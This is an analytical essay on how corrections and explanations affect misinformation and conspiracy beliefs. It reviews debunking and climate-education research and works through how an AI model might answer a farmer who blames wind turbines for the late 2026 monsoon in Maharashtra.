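Chan and Albarracin have a case, though. In their reply to Butler and colleagues, they define debunking as showing a claim to be false, not merely lowering belief in it, so a correction that leaves half the claim's influence in place has not debunked it. They also argue that estimates of correction and persistence are each biased when taken alone. Weak effects seem to be missing from the published studies of both, which makes corrections look more effective, and misinformation more persistent, than they are. When they pooled the two, the signs of bias largely went away.

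The point about bias is a good reason to treat 0.39 as an upper estimate, but not to prefer the pooled number, which still averages two different things even if opposite biases cancel out. An assistant deciding whether a correction is worth making needs to know how much belief will fall compared with saying nothing, and Butler and Simmons are right that the pooled average is misleading on that question.

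Researchers also disagree about how many people the meta-analysis has misled. Butler and colleagues estimate that 35% of the papers citing it used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracin went through the same 52 papers and counted six, or about 12%. The counts differ partly because classifying the papers takes judgement, as several repeat the words "not successful" without explaining how they interpret them.

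Hu, Lu and Yang reran the original data and code in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* and reproduced the main results. They then applied a Bayesian method that allows for publication bias, and found the data about 1.4 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none. That is barely evidence either way, and it concerns the pooled estimate, so it does not settle what that estimate means.

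This argument has limited bearing on which reply an assistant should choose, because none of these averages separates out corrections that name another cause. The best evidence on those corrections still comes from experiments that use short fictional stories.

### From a fictional fire to a conspiracy theory

Those stories differ from conspiracy theories, so we should be cautious about generalizing from them. The students in Michigan had believed in the paint and gas for only a few minutes and had no stake in them. They had no reason to distrust the police investigator, who made both the claim and the retraction. Their alternative was also a more exciting story than the original, with a crime in place of an accident. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory usually has to accept an accident, or a natural cause such as the weather, in place of a crime.

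Little research has directly tested whether offering another cause reduces conspiracy beliefs. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, found that about half of the interventions were priming tasks, such as putting people in an analytical frame of mind before asking about their beliefs. These tasks do not tell people what actually happened. Ten of the fifteen lowered belief significantly, but their effects were mostly small.

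Stasielowicz's meta-analysis is more informative because it examines the features of interventions across 273 effects. Dolan reports that fact-checking helped when it dealt with details such as dates, timelines and numbers, and that offering an alternative explanation can also make a message more persuasive. Ridicule and lessons in general scepticism did worse. The average effect was small, but results varied widely, and some interventions seemed to strengthen conspiracy beliefs.

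I would not put much weight on the finding about alternatives by itself. Stasielowicz compared studies that offered another explanation with studies that did not, and the two sets may differ in other respects. Most of the studies measured belief immediately after the intervention, so we cannot tell from them whether the effect of an alternative lasts longer than that of a denial, as one would hope if it repairs a person's understanding of events. Participants can also often guess a study's purpose when it presents arguments against a theory, and may answer accordingly. This is a main reason for the high risk of bias, although *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* found no link between a study's risk of bias and the size of its effect.

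A further difficulty, which the warehouse experiments could not reveal, is that people who believe a conspiracy theory have usually heard the other cause already. Someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center knows that the official account blames aircraft and fire. Naming the fire again fills no gap, because the person has considered it and rejected it. They lack an explanation of how the aircraft and fire could bring down the towers.

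## Teaching how the system works

Global warming is a useful test of whether a missing explanation matters, because most people have heard the official cause but hardly anyone can explain how it works. Ranney and Clark, in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, asked 270 people, most of them visitors to parks in San Diego, to describe the mechanism. Only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat. Nobody correctly described the difference between the light that reaches Earth and the energy that leaves it, which the whole effect depends on. Yet 80% accepted that the planet was warming. People who knew more were more likely to accept it, but the correlation was only 0.22, and it cannot show which came first.

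### Four hundred words on the greenhouse effect

Ranney and Clark wrote an explanation of global warming, about 400 words long and readable in roughly two minutes, to test whether teaching the mechanism changes minds. In their account, sunlight, most of it visible, warms the ground. The Earth also gives off light, but because it is cooler than the sun, this light is infrared, which carries less energy. Greenhouse gases such as carbon dioxide and methane let visible light through but absorb infrared. The air therefore warms and emits more infrared, which the gases may absorb again, perhaps many times, before the energy returns to space. This delay keeps Earth warm enough to live on. Since about 1750, carbon dioxide has risen by 40% and methane by 150%, so energy leaves more slowly and the temperature rises. An extra paragraph explains that oxygen and nitrogen do not absorb infrared because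 the electric charge of their molecules stays symmetrical even when they vibrate.

This mechanistic explanation also contains an opening appeal to what scientists believe, two percentages that serve as evidence, and a remark that the sun's energy has stayed about the same, which rules out a rival cause. The experiments therefore test a good explanation in the everyday sense, with some counterevidence mixed in.

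In three experiments, university students and online workers answered the same questions before and after reading the text. In two of these experiments, Ranney and Clark tested people again, about four days later for the students and about five and a half days later for the workers. They scored knowledge from people's written explanations, and acceptance of global warming from ratings of statements about whether it is real and whether humans cause it.

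| Average score | Before | Just after | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 students, knowledge (0 to 9) | 3.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| 80 students, acceptance (1 to 9) | 6.20 | 6.54 | 6.44 |
| 38 online workers, knowledge (0 to 9) | 1.9 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 38 online workers, acceptance (1 to 9) | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Knowledge rose a lot, but the students' acceptance rose by only about 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It was still up by three points four days later, though that gain barely reached statistical significance on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than the usual two-sided test. Only 28 of the workers took the follow-up test.

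Conservatism had almost no correlation with how much a worker's acceptance rose. Of the eight most conservative workers, five became more accepting and one became slightly less so. With so few people, there could still be a modest political difference, but the results count against the fear that explaining the science drives conservatives further away.

People who have just read an explanation may also give the answers they think the researcher wants. Ranney and Clark checked for this by having some students answer only after reading, and reported no sign of it. Testing people weeks later is a better safeguard, because they have less reason to please the researcher by then. In a fifth experiment, 63 high school students had three 15-minute lessons on the mechanism in one week. Their stated intentions to protect the environment were still slightly higher 34 days later.

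### Seven numbers did as well

Ranney and Clark then ran a study that left the mechanism out. They asked 38 online workers to guess seven statistics, then showed them the true values. For example, Glacier National Park had about 150 glaciers in 1850 and 25 at the time of the study. Average acceptance rose from 6.4 to 6.8, or 5 points out of 100, slightly more than either group in the table gained from reading the text.

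These were separate, small experiments, so the difference between them means little. The result is still a problem for the view that the mechanism is what persuades people. It is also somewhat uncertain, because an earlier version with Berkeley students found no effect, and Ranney and Clark changed the method before trying again. They mention a later repeat with a larger gain that lasted nine days.

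The figures and the text did, however, have opposite effects on how much people thought they knew. The students rated their knowledge higher after reading the text (5.6, up from 4.5 on a nine-point scale), while the workers rated theirs lower after seeing the figures (4.2, down from 5.2), probably because their guesses had been so far off. The two may also work best together. In the high school experiment, one class group learned the mechanism along with six climate statistics, while another learned the mechanism and six unrelated statistics. After 34 days, the first group had kept more than twice as much of what it had learned about the mechanism.

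Figures can also persuade people of the wrong thing. Ranney and Clark gave 104 Berkeley students accurate but misleading statistics about the climate. They have not published those statistics, but they give a similar example, that Earth cooled by 0.2°F between 1940 and 1975, which leaves out more than a century of warming. Students who saw two of the statistics fell in average acceptance from 6.5 to 6.2. Those who saw eight averaged 5.9 and rated their own knowledge at 2.9.

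Ranney and Clark expect people who know the mechanism to be harder to mislead in this way. They reason that a person who denies the problem has to explain how extra greenhouse gas could fail to warm the planet, and that no good rival mechanism exists. Knowing the mechanism can therefore "break ties" when people hear conflicting figures from sources they cannot judge. This would be the best argument for teaching mechanisms instead of statistics, but Ranney and Clark did not test it. To do so, researchers would teach one group the mechanism and another the honest statistics, then show both groups the misleading ones.

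Other research also does not single out mechanisms as especially effective. In *Supporting Climate Change Understanding with Novel Data Estimation Instruction, and Epistemic Prompts*, undergraduates who worked with climate data had fewer misconceptions afterwards than those who read an expository text, but the two groups found climate change about equally plausible. Ranney and Velautham (2021), in *Climate change cognition and education*, conclude that there is no single solution to denial and that diverse kinds of information raise acceptance.

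### Later tests of the same lesson

Taube, Ranney and colleagues repeated the test with stricter comparisons, mostly in Germany, in *Increasing People's Acceptance of Anthropogenic Climate Change with Scientific Facts*. In one study, 178 people read the 400-word text, a simpler version that used only the image of a greenhouse, or an unrelated text about communication research. Knowledge scores were 4.57, 3.38 and 2.17 out of 9, so the full mechanism taught the most. Acceptance barely differed, at 7.00, 7.05 and 6.97, but a study this small would miss a gain the size of the Berkeley students' about half the time.

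In the next study, 219 people watched a four-minute video on the mechanism, a video on the consequences of climate change in Germany and Bangladesh, or no video. Only the mechanism video clearly improved people's understanding of the greenhouse effect. Acceptance rose by 0.20 points after the mechanism video, by 0.21 after the consequences video and by 0.03 without a video. Both videos told viewers that humans are warming the planet, so people may have responded to that message or given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

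An American study also compared explaining the mechanism with explaining the consequences. In *Addressing Global Warming Denialism*, Rotman, Weber and Perkins (2020) concluded from three experiments that explaining the mechanism changes beliefs. In the first, 140 online workers read about the mechanism, read about the consequences or read nothing. Those who read about the mechanism did better on a quiz, but average belief in global warming was about the same in the three groups, at 5.91, 5.79 and 6.00 respectively on a seven-point scale.

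Rotman and colleagues reach their conclusion indirectly. People who read about the mechanism reported learning more, and people who reported learning more had stronger beliefs. But the researchers controlled only what people read, not who understood it. Someone who already accepts global warming may be more willing to read about it or to say the text was instructive. Rotman and colleagues acknowledge that the link between understanding and belief is only correlational.

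The larger effect they report among conservatives has the same weakness. In the first experiment, each extra point of reported learning went with about half a point more belief among the more conservative participants and almost none among the more liberal ones, many of whom were probably near the top of the scale already. The pattern was similar in the other two experiments, though borderline in the third. So conservatives who understood the greenhouse effect tended to believe in global warming more, but this does not show that the explanation persuaded them. Some participants refused to engage and told the researchers that they would not waste time on "propaganda". In the third experiment, the researchers dropped 30 of the 179 recruits because they wrote nothing or copied the question, and Rotman and colleagues suspect that people like these were the least willing to take in the information.

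Better evidence about conservatives comes from Joslyn and Demnitz, who worked in an independent laboratory. According to Taube and colleagues, they found in 2020 that people who read an adapted version of the Berkeley explanation would contribute more money to a climate cause, and that the effect was largest among conservatives.

### Learning a fact without using it

If an explanation repairs someone's mental model, it should change what they expect to happen. *Understanding intuitive theories of climate change* (Schotsch and Powell, 2022) tested this by asking 400 Americans how likely various events were by 2040, such as warming of more than 1.5°C or much more frequent droughts. They also estimated how likely warming would be if the world cut its emissions to near zero, and if it did not. Their answers were largely consistent with one another, which suggests that they had some sort of causal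 model in mind. The next day, 252 of them came back, and some watched a three-minute video from Ranney's group about the greenhouse effect.

Viewers learned from the video, doing much better on a quiz than people who had not seen it (d = 1.27). But they did not think warming was any more likely than before or see a stronger link between emissions and warming. Their support for climate policies rose very slightly.

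Schotsch and Powell suggest that viewers learned the facts without making them part of their intuitive theory. I think the reason is simpler. Most viewers already believed that cutting emissions would reduce warming, so the video explained the workings of a link they accepted. It did not tell them how much warming to expect by 2040, which they needed to know to change their estimates.

The most useful comparison comes from a trial in American schools. In *Complex influences of mechanistic knowledge, worldview, and quantitative reasoning on climate change*, Zummo, Donovan and Busch (2021) worked with 357 students in grades 9 to 11 (roughly ages 14 to 17). All of them analysed temperature and rainfall data, and about half also learned how burning fossil fuels strengthens the greenhouse effect. All the students then wrote a reply to someone who says that climate change isn't real because weather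 changes naturally. Since both groups had the data, the trial shows what learning the mechanism adds to evidence.

Students who learned the mechanism were more likely to write replies that accepted climate change, whatever their worldview, but the effect was small. In NC State's *Lessons for Educators on Teaching Climate Change*, an interview with the researchers, Busch says that knowledge explained 2% of the variation in students' acceptance, while worldview and other factors explained 25%. Two per cent is roughly an effect size of 0.3, which is reasonable for a 45-minute lesson.

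Better quantitative reasoning went with more acceptance among students with liberal worldviews and less among those with conservative worldviews. Conservative students who were good with data usually acknowledged the changes in the lesson's figures but attributed them to natural variation. Zummo and colleagues recommend that teachers explain why the data fit human causes better than the alternatives, and avoid making acceptance feel like a threat to a student's identity.

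### Why explain at all?

Schotsch and Powell borrowed their approach from research on health education. Its supporters recommend finding the gap in people's intuitive theory and giving them just enough explanation to fill it. They argue that a list of unconnected facts or rules is hard to remember and easy to doubt, while a coherent explanation lets people work out what to do in situations nobody has told them about. The explanation should also be short, since extra detail can obscure the causal link that matters. For example, an explanation of why to finish a course of antibiotics should include the fact that the hardiest bacteria die last, but it doesn't need the molecular biology.

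One example, cited by Schotsch and Powell, is a handwashing lesson that Au and colleagues gave schoolchildren in Hong Kong after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease. Earlier research had shown that children think of germs rather like dust. When asked why a piece of fish left on the counter smells worse and worse, they said that more bacteria fall on it, and almost never that the bacteria multiply. So one group learned that germs are living things that survive for hours on cool surfaces, die when people cook or disinfect them, and enter the body through the eyes, nose and mouth. The other group had lessons that their teachers based on health department materials, covering symptoms, complications and lists of things to do and avoid.

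Before the lessons, 14% of the children washed their hands when the researchers asked them to pack crackers for other children. Afterwards, the researchers asked them to fold paper napkins for a party. This time, 41% of the group that had learned how germs live washed their hands first, compared with still 14% of the group with the list of rules.

This is impressive because the researchers watched what the children did in a situation the lesson had not covered, and compared them with children who had also had serious lessons. But the children knew little about germs, so they had no rival theory to give up, and they had no reason to distrust their teacher.

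Other attempts to change behaviour by changing people's explanations have had little success. *Changing Explanatory Theories vs. Changing Norms* (Knobe, 2024) lists several that looked promising before psychologists began trying to replicate old results. Teaching students that ability can grow doesn't seem to raise their achievement. Changing people's beliefs about free will doesn't seem to affect whether they cheat, and changing their beliefs about genetics has little effect on how they judge punishment. Knobe tentatively suggests that no ten-minute intervention of this kind changes behaviour, but that slow changes in a community's norms do.

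The handwashing result is a counterexample, at least for the hours or days after a lesson. Knobe's doubts are also mostly about behaviour, while an assistant answering a false claim is trying to improve a belief. Knobe accepts that beliefs can shift in ten minutes, for instance when someone has no idea why most chess grandmasters are men and then reads a well-supported explanation. A commenter on the post objects that this is the easy case, because forming a new belief is much easier than changing an existing one. That objection applies to conspiracy theories, because believers usually already have an explanation and have often defended it to other people.

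### From accepting a science to giving up a plot

A few experiments have tested whether short science lessons reduce conspiracy beliefs. *Scientific literacy undermines conspiracy beliefs* (Hedrih, 2024) describes ten studies by Nathan Allred and Lisa Bolton. In one, people watched a video about either nuclear energy or a historical topic, then gave their opinion of a claim that cancer rates rose after the first nuclear reactor was built. In another, the science video explained the difference between correlation and causation. Both science videos lowered conspiracy belief compared with the history videos.

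The second video dealt with the flaw in the argument, which is that cancer could have become more common for other reasons, such as people living longer. It did not have to explain anything about reactors. So these results support teaching something relevant, but not necessarily a mechanism. A plain list of counterevidence might have worked as well, since the history videos had no bearing on the claim.

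Two further findings are encouraging. Scientific literacy reduced conspiracy belief when people reasoned about the topic, but not when the researchers asked them to make up a story about it. The link was strongest when the evidence for the claim was weak. That is better than the result with the question-asking chatbot, where reflection weakened beliefs about food just as readily. But Hedrih notes that people could probably guess what results the researchers wanted, and does not report how large the effects were.

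I expect the learning to carry over to conspiracy theories better than the persuasion. The German participants learned the mechanism about equally well whether or not they cared about the environment, and in the first experiment by Rotman and colleagues, conservatives did as well on the quiz as liberals. Someone who suspects explosives at the World Trade Center can probably learn how a heated beam sags if they are willing to read about it, even if they don't change their mind.

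Explaining a mechanism is less likely to persuade people to reject a claim about a plot, because the mechanism and the plot can both be true. The sea can be warm, for example, and tampering can still have happened. In the climate experiments, by contrast, the mechanism was most of the claim that people were asked to accept. Someone who understands that carbon dioxide traps heat, and knows that humans have added a great deal of it, is most of the way to accepting human-caused warming. Even in that research, the students who resisted best were the ones with another explanation available.

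An explanation counts against a rival when the two predict different things. If a brighter sun were warming the planet, the upper atmosphere should have warmed too, but it has cooled while the air below has warmed, as expected from greenhouse gases. A student who blames natural variation has to account for this pattern, but could accept an explanation of the greenhouse effect alone without changing their view. If the sea delayed the farmer's rains, the rains should also have come late in neighbouring countries where nobody seeds clouds, which the farmer can check.

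## A worked example: why the rains came late

Satara and Sangli are farming districts in Maharashtra, a state on India's west coast. In the early 2000s, during a run of droughts, many people there came to believe that wind turbines were driving the monsoon away. Outlook's *Tilting At The Windmills* reports their claim that turbines on a plateau about 900 metres up in the hills scattered the rain clouds and had caused four droughts in a row. The opposition parties accused the state government of protecting the politicians and industrialists who owned nearly a thousand of the turbines.

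The timing made this a reasonable suspicion, because the turbines went up as the rains failed. BVQI's *CDM Validation Report*, an audit of a wind project, lists 0.8 megawatts of wind power in Maharashtra for 1997, 117 for 2000 and 251 for the next two years together. Villagers had other reasons to distrust the companies. Land Conflict Watch's *Farmers oppose Suzlon windmills in Maharashtra's Sangli and Satara* reports that by January 2009, people in just four subdistricts of Sangli had filed 699 complaints of fraudulent land purchase.

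In May 2004, Satara held a general shutdown (*bandh*) over its wind turbines, and legislators from both government and opposition wanted the state to stop the turbines until the monsoon arrived. The energy minister refused, citing private investment of about 20 billion rupees and an expert committee that had yet to report, according to Business Standard's *Demand to halt wind mill projects rejected* (2004). A BBC report quoted in Kumar's *Trees and Wind Farms* says protesters also tried to sabotage several turbines.

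The public already had an official answer. Rajya Sabha's *Study on effect of windmills on rainfall* (2003), a record from the upper house of India's parliament, gives the India Meteorological Department's whole finding, that structures such as windmills do not affect rainfall. It includes no reasons. Satara still shut down five months later, though nobody can know whether a fuller answer would have worked better.

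When the same rumour spread in Tamil Nadu, in the south, the wind industry tried to rebut it with rainfall figures. Business Standard's *Windmills allay public fears* (2003) reports that the industry's association pointed to 50 to 133 mm of rain in turbine areas over ten days in October. But ten days of rain are poor evidence about a whole season, and the figures came from the businesses under suspicion.

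### How the monsoon gets to Maharashtra

In March the noon sun is overhead at the equator. By late June it is overhead at 23.4° north, a line that crosses India just north of Maharashtra. The trade winds of the two hemispheres meet in a belt near the equator, where the air rises, cools and drops its moisture as rain. This rain belt follows the sun north with a lag of some weeks.

The land pulls the belt much further north over South Asia than it goes over the open ocean. Sunlight warms only a shallow layer of soil, while waves mix the sea's warmth through tens of metres of water, so the land heats faster. By May, afternoon temperatures on the inland plains often pass 40°C while the Arabian Sea stays near 30°C. Air over the hot land rises, the pressure beneath it falls, and moist air flows in from the sea. Much of this air starts south of the equator, and the Earth's rotation bends its path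 so that it reaches India from the southwest.

On the west coast the wind has to climb a long range of hills. It drops most of its water on the seaward side, where Mumbai normally gets 526 mm of rain in June. Much of Satara, Sangli and the neighbouring district of Solapur lies behind the hills, in a rain shadow. UNDP's *'Everything has turned upside down' in Sangole*, a report from one such area, describes a long-standing cycle of good rain and drought.

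The Meteorological Department declares the start of the monsoon over Kerala, near India's southern tip. After 10 May, it looks for at least 2.5 mm of rain on two consecutive days at 60% of 14 chosen stations, along with deep westerly winds and enough cloud offshore. The official date is a convention for a coastline, so a village can get rain before it or stay dry long after.

The monsoon normally reaches Kerala on 1 June, with a standard deviation of nearly a week, according to *Timely Onset Of Monsoon Over Kerala* (Sharma, 2026), a bulletin from the forecasting company Skymet. If the dates follow a bell curve, the monsoon should be more than a week late in about one year in six. The latest start in roughly 150 years of records was 18 June 1972, 17 days late. A delay that long would be expected about once in 130 years, so even the record fits ordinary variation.

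### What made 2026 late

In 2026 the department forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, but it arrived on 4 June, three days after the normal date, which is not unusual (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*). The rains then moved quickly up the coast and by 8 June had reached Harnai, a small town south of Mumbai, where they stalled. They reached Mumbai about two weeks after the normal date of 11 June (Arasu, 2026, *Delayed rains bring water shortages to cities and uncertainty to farms*), so most of the delay arose on the way north.

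The immediate cause was weak weather systems. Low-pressure areas over the Bay of Bengal, on the other side of India, help draw the monsoon inland and northwards. There were none in mid-June, and Palawat (2026), in *Monsoon Stalls Over West Coast; Mumbai Rains Likely Delayed By Another Week*, attributes the slow advance to their absence. *Maharashtra Monsoon Delay*, in the Marathi newspaper Pudhari, also lists El Niño and weak winds over the Arabian Sea as causes.

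El Niño is a warming of the central and eastern Pacific. The warm water draws the region of rising air towards it, so more air sinks over South Asia, which tends to weaken the monsoon. But India had a normal monsoon in 1997, during one of the strongest El Niños on record. In 2026 the department expected El Niño to be weak in June and moderate to strong only by September, according to The Hitavada's *S-W monsoon arrives in Keralam* (2026). El Niño therefore looks like a better explanation for the whole season, which ended 13% below average, than for two lost weeks in June. An assistant that blames El Niño alone for the late start has not checked either of Johnson and Seifert's conditions for a good alternative cause, which are that it was at work at the right time and that it was strong enough.

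A slower tropical cycle, the Madden-Julian oscillation, also affects when the monsoon starts. A zone of heavy cloud, followed by a zone of clear skies, travels east around the tropics in roughly 30 to 60 days. When the cloudy zone reaches the Indian Ocean, it often helps the monsoon begin, while the clear zone can delay it. Related waves of rain move north across India during the season, causing wet spells and breaks in the rain. The South China Morning Post's *Dry, wet, dry again* (2026) reports a sharp swing of this kind, in which about a month's rain fell in one week after the fifth-driest June on record.

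### What cloud seeding can do

People suspect cloud seeding as well as turbines, with some reason. In 1967 the United States ran a secret rain-seeding project, code-named GROMET, over the Indian state of Bihar, according to Down To Earth's *Governing the clouds*. An assistant would therefore be wrong to tell a farmer that nobody had ever secretly seeded India's clouds, though the Bihar project was meant to produce rain, not delay it.

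A written answer to the Parliament of India explains cloud seeding, which works only on existing clouds. An aircraft burns flares that release salt in clouds warmer than freezing and silver iodide in colder ones. Water collects on the salt, or ice forms on the silver iodide, until the drops or crystals are heavy enough to fall.

India's best evidence comes from a trial in 2018 and 2019 at Solapur, in the dry country behind the hills. Cloud seeding raised rainfall by about 18%, or 8.67 mm, over 100 square kilometres in the two hours after the flights, according to Science Chronicle (2025). Only 20 to 25% of cumulus clouds responded. The extra rain came to about 867 million litres, a useful amount for a few villages, but Maharashtra is roughly 3,000 times the size of the trial area.

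The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations' weather agency, says weather systems involve far too much energy for anyone to create rainstorms or redirect the winds that carry moisture into a region. According to a text for CENAPRED, Mexico's disaster-prevention centre, there is no proof that cloud seeding increases rain over economically important areas, despite measured changes in single cloud systems.

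Delaying a monsoon would be harder still. Someone would have to stop rain from forming across an entire state for two weeks, but trials have shown only a small increase in rain over a small area for a couple of hours. In theory, adding too many particles could leave a cloud with droplets too small to fall, which is the nearest thing to a scientific basis for stealing rain. No field trial has held back rain this way over anything like a state. Ending a drought by seeding is also difficult. In its account of the 2002 drought, a ministry told the Parliament of India that such conditions offer few clouds to seed, and Hindustan Times' *Karnataka's ₹28.5-crore cloud seeding plan runs into weather hurdle* (2026) reports that meteorologists doubted a neighbouring state's plan to try.

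### Where the two explanations differ

If turbines in the hills scatter the clouds, places upwind should still get their usual rain. One Maharashtra politician even claimed that the diverted clouds had raised rainfall on the coast by 40%. But in June 2026 the coast was dry too. Mumbai's rain comes straight off the Arabian Sea without passing over Satara's turbines, yet *Monsoon Lingering Short Of Mumbai* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the city's Santacruz weather station had recorded only 13.1 mm by the middle of the month.

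The stall also covered too wide an area for the turbines to explain. Sharma (2026) reports in *NLM Stalls On Either End* that the eastern end of the monsoon's front stopped at Muzaffarpur in Bihar on 12 June, and that the national rainfall deficit had reached 35% within days. Muzaffarpur is about 1,500 kilometres from Harnai. A single weak monsoon would cause delays at both ends, but the turbine theory needs a separate cause for the delay in Bihar.

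Then the rain came, while the turbines were still standing. If they had held back the clouds in June, they should have held them back in July too. Sangli is an older example. The government counted 1,040 turbines in Maharashtra in April 2005, according to Lok Sabha's *Wind Energy* (2005), and that summer Sangli was flooded by a river that rises in the hills of Satara.

Droughts from before the turbines are weaker evidence against the claim than they look. Satara and Sangli suffered badly in 1972, which shows that rain can fail there without turbines. But SANDRP's *How is 2012-13 Maharashtra drought worse than the one in 1972* (2013), from a network that studies dams and rivers, compared monsoon rainfall in 17 districts in 1972 and 2012. Thirteen were wetter in 2012, and the four drier ones were Satara, Sangli, Dhule and Jalna. The first three have large wind farms, so someone who believes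 turbines reduce rain could fairly ask about the comparison. However, two years out of more than a century cannot separate the effect of turbines from chance, and the difference in Satara was under 7%. A proper test would use every year on record and compare similar districts with and without turbines.

The popular argument that monsoon clouds pass far above the blades also fails for Satara. Sharma's *Are Windmills Driving The Rainfall Away*, an article about the same rumour in neighbouring Madhya Pradesh, points out that cloud bases there are usually more than 1,500 metres above sea level and only occasionally as low as 900 to 1,000. The argument works in Shajapur, which lies at 443 metres, but the Satara turbines stand at about 900 metres, where residents can see low clouds drift through them. It is safer to argue from scale. According to the same article, the monsoon flow is 5 to 6 kilometres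 deep, while the wake of a turbine with a 40-metre rotor fades within about 400 metres. Large wind farms can leave much longer wakes, and none of this rules out a slight effect on local drizzle, but it does rule out turbines as the reason the rains reached Mumbai late.

In 2004 an opposition politician proposed closing the turbines for a year to see whether rainfall improved. After several droughts, the next year is likely to be wetter whatever anyone does, so a shutdown would probably have appeared to work.

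### Three replies to the same message

A question on the India Water Portal website, *Can windmills influence the rainfall of a place*, shows how the suspicion reaches an adviser. Ashwini, a woman in Sangola, in the rain shadow, writes that her village had enough water ten years earlier but now gets no rain. She says that some people blame windmills and that cutting trees may be the reason, and asks whether it is true.

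Suppose a farmer in the hills south of Pune sends an AI assistant a similar message in November 2026. The farmer writes that the rain came two weeks late, that people say the windmills push the clouds away, and that nobody will stop the windmills because politicians own them, then asks if this is true. The three replies below are illustrations written for this comparison, and nobody has tested them on farmers.

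Illustration, flat rebuttal:

> No, that isn't true. Windmills do not affect rainfall, and nobody is keeping the rain from your village.

Illustration, counterevidence:

> I don't think the windmills delayed your rain. Mumbai's monsoon comes straight off the sea, without crossing your hills, and it was about two weeks late too. Bihar, some 1,500 km away, was also still waiting for rain in mid-June. In July India got about a month's rain in a single week, and if some of that fell on your fields, the windmills were there then too. Satara also had a severe drought in 1972, long before the windmills. You are right to ask who owns them, since in 2004 a state minister demanded that colleagues with stakes in wind projects resign, but their ownership doesn't explain why the rain was late.

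Illustration, mechanistic explanation:

> The windmills are very unlikely to have delayed your rain, which comes in on a sea wind 5 or 6 km deep. A windmill stirs only the bottom of that wind. By May the sun has made the land hotter than the sea, so hot air rises over the land and damp air flows in from the Arabian Sea to replace it. The hills lift that air, it cools, and rain falls. Storms over the Bay of Bengal help to pull the rain north. In the middle of June there was no such storm and the sea wind was weak, so the rain stopped near Harnai. El Niño, a warming of the Pacific Ocean, may have weakened the wind, but I can't say by how much. Mumbai, which gets its rain straight off the sea, also waited two weeks. Next June, you can check the weather department's monsoon map. If the line has stopped across the whole state, the cause is bigger than your hills. If villages near the windmills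 keep getting less rain than similar villages further along the hills, I may be wrong. It's also fair to ask who owns the windmills, but that is a separate question.

| | Flat rebuttal | Counterevidence | Mechanistic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right about the delay, too sweeping about rainfall in general | Each fact holds, though 1972 proves little | Right about the cause, with simplified physics |
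| Fit to the farmer's reasons | Addresses neither the late rain nor the owners | Addresses both, but gives no cause for the delay | Gives a cause, and spends one sentence on the owners |
| Stated uncertainty | None | A mild "I don't think" | Leaves El Niño's share open and names a result that would count against it |
| Checkable predictions | None | Past records only | Past records and next June's map |
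| Length | 18 words | About 120 words | About 210 words |

The mechanistic reply does best on uncertainty and predictions, but it has a weakness that the table doesn't show. A farmer told that hot land draws in the rain might remember a scorching May and ask why the rain didn't come sooner. Heat alone does not bring the monsoon, and drought years are often hotter because there is no rain to cool the ground. To stay short, the reply leaves out the shifting rain belt and the weeks-long oscillations, so answering that objection would take a second message. Its best argument, the delay in Mumbai, also comes from the counterevidence.

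If the reply should match the reason for the belief, this farmer needs both counterevidence and a causal explanation. The farmer suspects the windmills because they are going up near the fields and because of who profits, and the counterevidence addresses both reasons directly. It doesn't explain why the rain was late, which the farmer will want to know before buying seed. A good answer might therefore start with Mumbai, explain the mechanism in two or three sentences, and offer more. We would need experiments on AI conversations to learn how much text people will take in.

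The assistant should also ask which village the farmer means. The monsoon had reached some southern parts of the region by 8 June, close to the normal date. A farmer there may be describing a dry spell after the official start, and neither longer reply fits that case.

### Two explanations that go wrong

An explanation can be correct and still fail to answer the person. This is an illustration:

> The Indian summer monsoon is a seasonal reversal of winds, driven by the uneven heating of land and sea and the northward movement of the intertropical convergence zone. In May, winds crossing the equator strengthen and feed a low-level jet over the Arabian Sea. El Niño, the Indian Ocean Dipole, and variations within the season, including the Madden-Julian oscillation, affect when the monsoon begins.

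Every sentence is true, but the reply never mentions windmills. A farmer who already thinks that powerful people are hiding something could reasonably take the omission as evasion. The reply also names parts of the system without explaining how any of them affects the rain, so the farmer cannot use it to judge the next rumour or ask a sensible follow-up question.

The opposite mistake is to give a clear story that is too certain, as in this illustration:

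> El Niño warmed the Pacific this year, so the monsoon was bound to arrive two weeks late. El Niño will be gone next year, so you can expect your first rain on 10 June and plan to have your seed in the ground by the 12th.

This is easy to follow and would probably please the farmer more than the honest version. But El Niño was still developing in early June, and even a strong one does not guarantee a poor monsoon. No one can predict the date of next year's first rain on one farm. In 2026 the official forecast for Kerala, made eleven days ahead, was off by nine days. On 10 June, Sharma (2026) predicted in *Southwest Monsoon To Miss Normal Date Over Mumbai* that the rains would reach Mumbai around 15 June, which was about a week too early. Forecasters did much better with the season's total. Saha and colleagues report that the department's late-May forecast was 90% of average, with an error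 of about 4 points, and the season ended at 87%. An honest reply can say that El Niño makes a poor season more likely without giving a date for sowing.

False certainty costs farmers money when they sow and the seed dies, and it can also start a new conspiracy theory. According to NDTV, farmers in Beed, another district of Maharashtra, filed a police complaint after they sowed on a forecast of ample rain and lost their money. They accused the Meteorological Department of colluding with seed and pesticide makers to inflate its forecast.

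## Explaining in conversation: what the AI dialogue studies show

Nobody has tested the three replies to the farmer against one another. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which an AI argues with people about a conspiracy theory they already believe. The AI usually gives both evidence against the theory and an account of what happened instead, often in the same message, so it is much easier to tell that the conversations lower belief than which part of them is responsible.

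### The 2024 experiments

Costello and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and to say why. An AI model condensed each person's answers into a one-sentence claim, which the person rated from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned people to discuss either that theory or something unrelated with GPT-4 Turbo. After three rounds of messages, everyone rated the same claim again.

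The researchers gave the AI each person's reasons for believing the theory before the conversation and told it to talk the person out of the theory. They told the participants that the AI was neutral.

Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average. In one of the two experiments, the researchers followed up after ten days and two months and found that the effect had lasted. The conversations also lowered belief in unrelated conspiracy theories. People may have learned something general about weak evidence, or just become wary of agreeing with survey statements that sounded like conspiracy theories.

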